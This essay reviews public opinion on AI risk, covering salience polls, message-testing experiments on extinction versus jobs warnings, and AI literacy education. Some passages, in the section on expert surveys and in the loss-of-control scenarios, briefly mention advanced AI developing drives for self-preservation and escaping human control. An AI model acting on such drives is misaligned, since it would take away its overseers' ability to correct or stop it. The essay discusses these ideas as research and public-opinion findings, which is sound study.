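Experts don't choose their top concerns by severity alone either. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

AI ranks much higher when people can choose more issues and are asked to look further ahead. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. This is consistent with the 6%, because people can worry about AI over the next five years without basing their vote on it this year.

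The strictest test of salience is to ask people to name the most important problem without giving them a list, so that they have to think of AI themselves. The figures from The Argument and Public First can't replace that test, and because each is a single reading, they can't show whether AI rose in the ranking during 2026. The Argument also polled before September, when a series of warnings from inside the industry made the news, so AI may rank higher now.

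Opposition to local data centers did grow quickly, though people became no more pessimistic about AI in general. Between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center waves, four months apart, opposition to "the construction of new data centers in your area" rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### The gap between insiders and the public

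In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared August surveys of its own staff and of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future capabilities. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

People's expectations of AI progress affect how they judge the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a far higher chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Someone who expects a useful assistant in 2030 can reasonably feel calmer than someone who expects a machine that outdoes the best scientists, even if both reason equally well about risk. The staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at a company founded on high expectations of AI, and many of them own part of it. The gap between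 their views and the public's therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to public ignorance.

### Outside Europe and North America

Most of these polls are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In Public First's poll, Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

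Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI are almost equally common across 32 countries, and often the same people feel both. People in Asia and Latin America are more excited, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. Ipsos surveys people online, which in poorer countries tends to reach those who are richer and more urban than average, so the results may somewhat exaggerate the regional contrast.

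Most questions in these surveys are about feelings and benefits, so the results don't show that Nigerians or Indians think a catastrophe unlikely. Somebody whose village has no doctor has good reason to welcome an AI that can give medical advice. A campaign for a worldwide slowdown would still have to persuade many people who expect to gain from AI soon.

### Risk awareness moments

Some researchers hope that society will eventually reach a "risk awareness moment", after which enough of the relevant people worry about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. A safety agreement between frontier developers might require convincing only their leaders, while a national law requires convincing officials and perhaps voters.

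A warning shot, meaning an event such as a serious accident, could bring about a risk awareness moment, but so could a widely read book or years of slowly growing worry. The moment might never come if AI advances faster than opinion changes. It might also come too late, because an AI accident frightening enough to convince everybody could mean that systems capable of a catastrophe are already close.

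Whether Americans have reached this point depends on which of the four measures one uses. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows AI down. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Americans seem well past the threshold on concern but some way from it on salience, since 6% of voters in June named AI as one of their top two issues. Salience is the better guide for anything that requires a politician to take on a powerful industry.

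Nobody can observe when a measure becomes possible, only when a government adopts it. The Argument's data director, Lakshya Jain, compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will raise AI's salience. Governments can also take drastic measures without public alarm, as the US government's June order on Anthropic's models showed.

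Concern could also stop growing on one side of politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans think keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority. But if alarm about extinction comes to be seen as a left-wing position, a threshold that requires both parties will be harder to reach.

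### Whether awareness speeds up the race

An old objection to raising awareness is that people who learn how dangerous AI could become also learn how powerful it could become, and some of them will want to build it first. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the technology. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in it, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the warnings quite plausibly attracted ambitious people.

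*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a game theory model in which a moratorium serves a country's own interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes. Leaders' beliefs about that harm therefore matter, and warnings can change them.

An invented example, simpler than the paper's model, shows when this works. Two countries have both paused development. A country that breaks the pause gains a prize worth 100, but runs a 10% risk of a loss of control, which it values at −500. Breaking the pause has an expected value of 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the country will be tempted to do it.

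- If a campaign convinces its leaders that a loss of control would cost 2,000, breaking the pause is worth 100 − 200 = −100, and they keep to it.
- If the same campaign also convinces them that the prize is worth 300, breaking the pause is worth 300 − 200 = 100, twice as much as before anybody warned them.

The objection is therefore right about warnings that increase the perceived rewards of AI more than its perceived dangers. For example, telling a government that "whoever builds this will rule the world" is unlikely to frighten it.

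Fear is also more likely to sustain a pause than to start one. If a rival is already racing and creates the 10% risk regardless of what others do, a country that stays out faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Its leaders could be terrified and still join in. To stop, they would need some way to check that the rival had stopped too, and *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools of roughly this kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed, as signs that perceived danger drives policy. These suggest that governments were paying attention, but none of them obliged a country to slow down.

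The other reply is that the potential rewards of AI are no longer secret. President Trump already worries about losing the race to China, so better-informed voters would tell him nothing new about those rewards. Voters also seem to have different priorities from his. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same of competing with China. The objection still has force against privately briefing officials in a country that has not yet joined the race, but it is much weaker against informing the public in countries whose leaders have already joined.

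## What warnings about AI do to belief and action

A warning about AI can inform people, persuade them or alarm them. Informing people means giving them accurate facts and reasons, and it succeeds if they understand, whatever they then conclude. Persuading them means changing what they believe or do, and alarming them means making them afraid. Ruth, the retired physics teacher, is well informed about loss of control but not alarmed by it. Someone who has watched a film about killer robots may be alarmed without having learned anything true.

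Facts can change opinions about AI without alarming people. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers took orders from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, the experience had barely changed their views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could change opinions significantly.

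People can want different rules without doing anything to get them, so an experiment has to measure both belief and action to show that a warning mobilises people. Few experiments measure both.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics of the warnings used to argue. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and preregistered their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe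 but no less concerned about immediate harms. People still worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of the three proponents of the "missing quadrant", has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He distinguishes distracting individuals, which is all the experiments tested, from distracting the coalitions that influence policy. A government might have time for only one AI bill even if its voters can worry about several dangers at once. Narayanan doesn't think that kind of distraction has happened either.

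Glancing at headlines in a survey is a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not action. Their conclusion also doesn't cover the reverse effect, whether talking about jobs and chatbots reduces people's concern about extinction. Campaigners would need to know this before building a campaign on nearer harms.

### Which harms people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which warnings would make people act. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

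Market researchers call this best-worst scoring, or MaxDiff. In an invented example, 300 people each see the same four messages once. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" votes from its "best" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared:

| Invented message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take your job | 120 | 45 | (120 − 45) ÷ 300 = +0.25 |
| AI is harming children | 90 | 60 | (90 − 60) ÷ 300 = +0.10 |
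| AI will help terrorists build weapons | 60 | 75 | (60 − 75) ÷ 300 = −0.05 |
| AI will kill everyone | 30 | 120 | (30 − 120) ÷ 300 = −0.30 |

The method prevents people from calling everything "very important", as they tend to do when they rate messages one by one. But the scores always add up to zero, so they only compare messages with each other. One message has to come first and another last, whether all four would bring people out to protest or none would lead anyone to act.

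In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. An attack with such weapons could also be a catastrophe, so Americans were not rejecting every message about mass death.

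Respondents judged which messages would move them, which people often get wrong, and nobody in the test signed or joined anything. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could change the average considerably. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged zero. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and a policy institute, and they have a stake in the result because they want to build a public movement. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but they chose the messages, and a campaigner who believed in the extinction message might have written a better version of it.

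Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in March 2026. In its randomised, preregistered trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, eleven in all, and then reported how willing they were to act. They were also given a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum essay by a technology founder, gives the results as index scores, with environmental harm at 100, job loss at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction lowest at 14.

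The essay doesn't explain the index, whose meaning depends on its scale. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the most mobilising harm at 100 and measured the others against it. If zero means no effect, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm. But if reading about environmental harm raised the share of people willing to act by only 3 percentage points, reading about extinction would have raised it by about 0.4 points, and the best and worst messages would differ by less than 3 points.

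More than a quarter of the participants signed the petition, which is a lot for a survey. The essay gives only this total, which isn't evidence that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

The essay also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition, and because the townspeople had a specific decision to stop.

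Social Change Lab has its own interest in the results. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it offered its research as insights for a future AI safety movement. In its funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, it promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. It also acknowledged there the main weakness of such work, that messages that succeed in an experiment may fail outside it.

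### Why jobs led one study and not the other

The results differ partly because the American test had no environmental theme, so jobs could rank first there and still rank below the environment in Britain. But the missing theme can't be the whole explanation, because job loss was also among the weaker of the eleven British harms, even though people tend to mention it first without prompting.

Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. An American choosing between four messages may pick the one about the problem that worries them most. The British participants spent time considering a harm and then had to think about whether they would do anything about it. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An accountant might therefore choose the jobs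 message in a survey but respond to it by enrolling on a course rather than taking political action.

Anger may also matter. According to the essay, it was the only emotion in the British trial that predicted action. A company that drains a town's reservoir is an obvious target for anger, while someone who loses work to a general change in technology may not know whom to blame. But people already inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry, so the link doesn't prove that making people angry would make them act.

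The two studies also differ in country and date, though the extinction warning ranked last in both. Americans worried about living costs in late 2025 may have been especially receptive to a warning about work. Social Change Lab had planned American experiments alongside the British ones, and running the same trial in both countries would show how much of the difference in results comes from the country.

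### From a changed opinion to a signature

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning that changes what people want also changes what they do. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician saying that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read nothing.

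In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The warning raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about three percentage points less willing to sign, while the warning barely changed willingness. The paper's subtitle, which says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", is therefore a little misleading.

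The petitions were real ones on Change.org, and almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign. Only about 3% did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Some of this drop may be due to the survey company, which allowed a link to the petition only on the final screen, when people may have been tired of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't say whether the warning led more people to sign. Their warning was also about work, not catastrophe, and it predates most of the events that have since made AI frightening.

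The best evidence on belief and action comes from research on other causes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model chatted with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive campaign updates.

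The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also made attitudes to the petitions more favourable, but the instructions that improved attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most.

In the first experiment, telling the model to fill the conversation with information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, information increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques increased it the most, by 23.7 points.

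Hackenburg and colleagues report no significant correlation between effects on belief and effects on action, with coefficients of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second (0 means no relationship). These correlations compare sets of instructions, not people, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

It is also less precise than you would expect from the number of participants, because the first experiment compared only 15 conditions and the second only eight. A standard approximation gives an uncertainty range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the experiments could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The results about information are better evidence that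 attitudes and action can respond to different things.

Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mostly among those who had not. Most Americans already support independent safety standards for AI developers. If the British pattern applies to them, a campaign for such standards would gain more from asking its many inactive supporters to act than from winning over everyone else.

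These results may not carry over to AI risk. None of the eight petitions was about AI risk, the persuader was a machine that could patiently answer every objection, and the researchers paid people to take part. A campaigner with a leaflet has neither advantage. Signing a petition is also a much smaller commitment than joining an organisation or changing one's vote.

Psychologists found a similar gap between attitudes and action in 1965, when Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets improved students' opinion of vaccination, but only 3% of the students who received only the warning got vaccinated. When the booklet came with a campus map showing the health centre and a request to plan a time for the visit, 28% did. The level of fear made little difference to the vaccination rate, but students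 who received the map without any warning didn't get vaccinated.

Alarm can discourage effort. In a 2024 experiment on climate messages with 59,440 people in 63 countries, gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share information on social media, but they reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for planting real trees. Campaigners who judge warnings by how widely they spread could therefore choose ones that discourage action.

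### Warnings from executives and from events

The source of a warning affects how people receive it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script so researchers can see which lines they like.

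Engagious's July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details of the Hugging Face break-in had become public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

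This makes sense because a break-in is harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's warning that his own product could kill everyone. The executive may be sincere, but he may also be advertising how powerful the product is, and listeners can't easily tell which.

But the August script differed in other ways. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The break-in probably helped, but we can't tell how much, because Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random and doesn't give the number of participants. Engagious also didn't test whether the horror lasted. The effects in Battiston and colleagues' study had gone within about two months.

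An event may not need to be real to raise concern about AI. In 2024, Tabi Ward led a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several short stories about harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every story increased concern. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one set in an imagined future.

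That result fits the idea that people need to see how a harm would come about and what it would do to somebody. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that they respond only to harms that have already happened. The British trial points the same way, since reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. A reader can picture a machine choosing targets more readily than anything in the statement "AI could end humanity", which offers no image at all.

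### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why warnings about extinction perform badly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to themselves. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI, but the experiments above allow a rough test.

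#### Avoidance of death

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by holding on to their existing view of the world. If the theory is right, a title like that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gets attention but then makes most people reject the message.

Some people surely prefer not to think about dying, but that doesn't explain the ranking of the messages well. If it did, weapons of mass destruction would have done about as badly as extinction in the American test, and the nerve agent story would have failed. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines would have provoked denial, but they made people more concerned. In a project called Many Labs 4, more than a dozen laboratories also repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and failed to find the effect.

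#### Poor grasp of exponential growth

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it can do tasks that take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Someone who sees the length grow by one hour in the first six months and expects the same gain each time will predict tasks of only 11 hours, and will find a warning about 2030 absurd.

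Psychologists have documented this error in other subjects, including among educated people, so it plausibly makes some people think the danger is remote. But it explains disbelief better than inaction, since most voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely still didn't count AI among their top issues. The error also can't easily explain why people worry more about jobs than extinction, because a person who underestimates how fast AI improves should underestimate the threat to work as well.

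#### Lack of personal reference

The remaining explanation has the most support, though most of it is indirect. *Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) found that asking people to imagine a future involving themselves or people close to them was among the most effective ways to motivate climate action, and worked much better than common approaches such as telling people about their carbon footprint. Reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots are compelling for a similar reason, because any parent can imagine losing a child this way.

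But "personal" has to mean more than self-interest or first-hand experience. Americans over 65 responded especially strongly to the messages about jobs, though many must be retired, and messages about children came second among people who have none. Battiston and colleagues also concluded that people worry more about AI's effect on society's jobs than on their own. The workers with an AI boss had first-hand experience, and it barely changed their views. Being able to imagine a particular person coming to harm seems to help, even if that person is a stranger, as the victim in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was.

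*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that another barrier is powerlessness, because a story in which everybody dies leaves the audience with nobody to rescue and nothing to do. The paper wrongly credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues. Leventhal's map supports the idea, because it gave frightened students something to do. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and talk about how people could design AI differently. If powerlessness is the main problem, campaigners could keep the extinction message and add a specific request. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warning with and without something useful to do, but none of the AI studies above did so.

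### Whether campaigners should lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with worries about jobs, children and relationships. They argue that many separate worries can become one political cause, as air pollution, disappearing wildlife and energy security became "the environment". Laws written for an immediate harm can also help with other harms. A government that makes companies test chatbots for danger to teenagers will need inspectors, incident reports and rules on liability, and it could later use them for more dangerous systems.

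Engagious' groups backed six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn a system off in a crisis. A campaign for these measures may therefore not need to convince people that extinction is likely.

The main practical objection is that a campaign tends to get only what it asks for. If millions of parents demand protection for children, a government can set an age limit on chatbots, and most of them will be satisfied. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this could happen, and that symbolic measures might calm the public without making governments better at handling serious risks. They say campaigners would have to deliberately connect each near harm to wider reform. The environmental comparison is encouraging, but they call it a heuristic rather than a prediction, and one success is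 little evidence of how often such coalitions fail.

Warnings about extinction also persuade some audiences. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges that the campaign group ControlAI, with three staff, used them to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators at a briefing can ask questions and hear how the danger would arise, while someone scrolling past a headline can't. Among the public, too, a message that persuades one person in fifty to volunteer their weekends may be more valuable than one that wins mild agreement from half the country. Average survey scores can't distinguish between these two effects.

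Choosing a message because it tests well can also make a campaign less candid. Suppose a campaigner believes that AI will probably kill everyone and that its effect on jobs is a minor problem, but talks to people on their doorsteps about jobs because that message tests well. The people who sign may believe they have joined a movement to protect work. If they later learn the campaigner's main reason, they could reasonably feel used, and opponents will want to tell them. Withholding that reason would also weaken the argument for giving the public a say, since people can't make an informed choice without it.

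People who favor starting with AI's nearer harms can reply that choosing what to mention first is ordinary courtesy. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may start with the cough that brought them in and discuss cancer afterwards. That is honest as long as the doctor believes the cough matters and does go on to discuss cancer. Many campaigners care about both present and future harms from AI, and nothing in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggests that mentioning extinction would make their audience less concerned about the other harms.

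How much a campaign must disclose also depends on what it asks for. Someone who signs a petition for independent testing because they worry about their daughter's chatbot gets roughly what they wanted, whatever the organiser's reasons. But a worldwide halt to the most powerful AI would also deprive people of medicines and income they might otherwise have had. Worry about a chatbot doesn't justify that loss, so a campaign that wants a halt has to tell people about the risk of extinction before it asks them to sign.

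The script that Engagious found most persuasive begins with jobs, data centres and children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, then warns that AI could threaten people by itself, and ends with specific laws. None of the experiments compared an order like this with one that opens on extinction, or followed people long enough to see who was still active a year later.

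## Education about AI and its risks

Education about AI risk is meant to inform people, so it can succeed even when a student understands the arguments and then rejects them, an outcome that a campaigner would consider a failure.

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use AI systems and to judge what they do and what people say about them. Courses in it can have almost nothing in common, because teachers pursue three separate aims:

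- using AI, for example by writing clear instructions for a chatbot and checking its answers
- judging claims about AI's benefits and dangers
- guarding against harm, for example by hanging up on a suspicious call and ringing the real person back

Someone can be very good at using AI but bad at judging claims about it. Daniel, a hypothetical estate agent, works with a chatbot all day and checks its sources because he knows it sometimes makes them up. On the developer's website, he finds an advertisement for "our safest model yet, built with your family in mind". He also finds a test result showing that outside experts spent two weeks trying to get instructions for a nerve agent from the model and succeeded in 2 of 500 attempts. Daniel finds the advertisement more reassuring, though it is too vague for any evidence to contradict. He could learn from the test result who tried what and how often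 the safeguards failed, and then ask who paid the experts and what they didn't try. His work hasn't taught him to ask such questions because it doesn't involve dangerous uses of AI.

### The deficit model

Scholars of science communication have mostly rejected the deficit model, which assumes that people object to a technology because they lack facts about it. Those who set out to educate the public about a technology often make this assumption.

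In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science. If the model were right, the correlation should be much larger. On disputed subjects, knowledge can go with deeper division. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans from opposing cultural groups disagreed more about the risks of climate change if they were good at science and numbers. People can use these skills to defend what their own side already believes.

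The deficit model also assumes that the experts have the right facts. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks, but on a few farms they lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that scientists had relied on knowledge of how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, although the soil in the hills was acid peat. They had also ignored what the farmers knew about grazing. The farmers had good reason to distrust the scientists, and teaching them about radiation wouldn't have changed that.

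Two opposite versions of the deficit model are common in arguments about AI. Some people in the industry think the public fears AI because it doesn't understand the technology, while some campaigners think the same lack of understanding keeps the public from worrying enough. Both versions make it easy to assume that people who disagree just need to be taught more. Wilson takes the campaigners' view in *Effective AI Outreach*, attributing scepticism about AI risk to a lack of understanding rather than real disagreement.

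Facts about AI are still worth teaching. Many of the Americans whom Eom and colleagues surveyed thought that AI can do only what humans tell it to do, and a teacher can correct that quickly. But people who learn the facts won't necessarily agree with the teacher.

### What people who know more think

Some studies link knowledge of AI to optimism and others link it to caution, partly because researchers measure different kinds of knowledge. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, heavy users of AI were less pessimistic than people who never use it. But Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, in part because it seems magical to them. That impression may fade as they learn how AI works.

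Experts who know the ideas of AI safety research tend to be more concerned about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to seek certain things, such as its own survival. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

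Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, only 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23), though familiarity accounts for only roughly 5% of the variation in this opinion.

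Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, which extends the deficit model to experts. The data also fit other explanations. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, know terms like "instrumental convergence" because of their jobs. Only about 23 respondents knew that term well, so safety researchers could be a large part of that group.

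People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most hardly knew the term. Experts also have gaps in their own field, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so experts interested in safety may be overrepresented in the sample.

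### Whether a short lesson changes minds

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections to the argument. The audience then asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people. They asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

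The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to the next one up, "60–80%". The 50% and 70% are the midpoints of those ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who knew least beforehand moved most:

| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
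|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| a great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before and also moved up.

Chance is unlikely to explain the newcomers' answers. If each of the nine who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of all nine going up would have been 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. But there was no control group, such as people who heard a lecture on another subject, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed anyway. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

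The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and people who wouldn't have come may be harder to persuade. Kestin raised objections, but Soares was the only guest arguing for a position. An equally good speaker who thinks the danger is small might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he helped measure his own persuasiveness. It is reasonable to conclude that interested newcomers raised their estimates by the end of this talk, and that the talk probably contributed. Kestin and Soares didn't check whether the change lasted.

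Wilson reports an even larger response to much less teaching. A hundred Americans each read one of four short explainers about AI risk, spending an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of regulation. A story in which people gradually lose control of AI was the most effective, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

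This was a pilot, and Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, recruited 20 of the 100 participants from friends and family. Participants rated how much their opinions had changed instead of giving their opinions before and after, and again there was no control group. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so someone answering at random would report more concern 60% of the time.

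Field's survey had a stricter design. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the same statements again. One text, a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI, served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is consistent with the Harvard audience, in which eight of the ten self-described experts didn't change their minds.

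None of these three studies tested what participants had learned. A bad argument can raise someone's estimate just as a good one can, and a higher estimate is an improvement only if the old one was too low. To measure education, researchers could ask people to explain how a loss of control might happen and to give the best reason for doubting it, then repeat the questions six months later.

### What schools teach

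On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. They had published a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries. The framework includes examples for the classroom, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*.

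The OECD's framework defines AI literacy as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let pupils understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*. Evaluating an output is a narrower skill than evaluating a claim about AI, so a pupil who can find the mistake in a chatbot's history essay won't necessarily know how to check whether the chatbot is safe to release.

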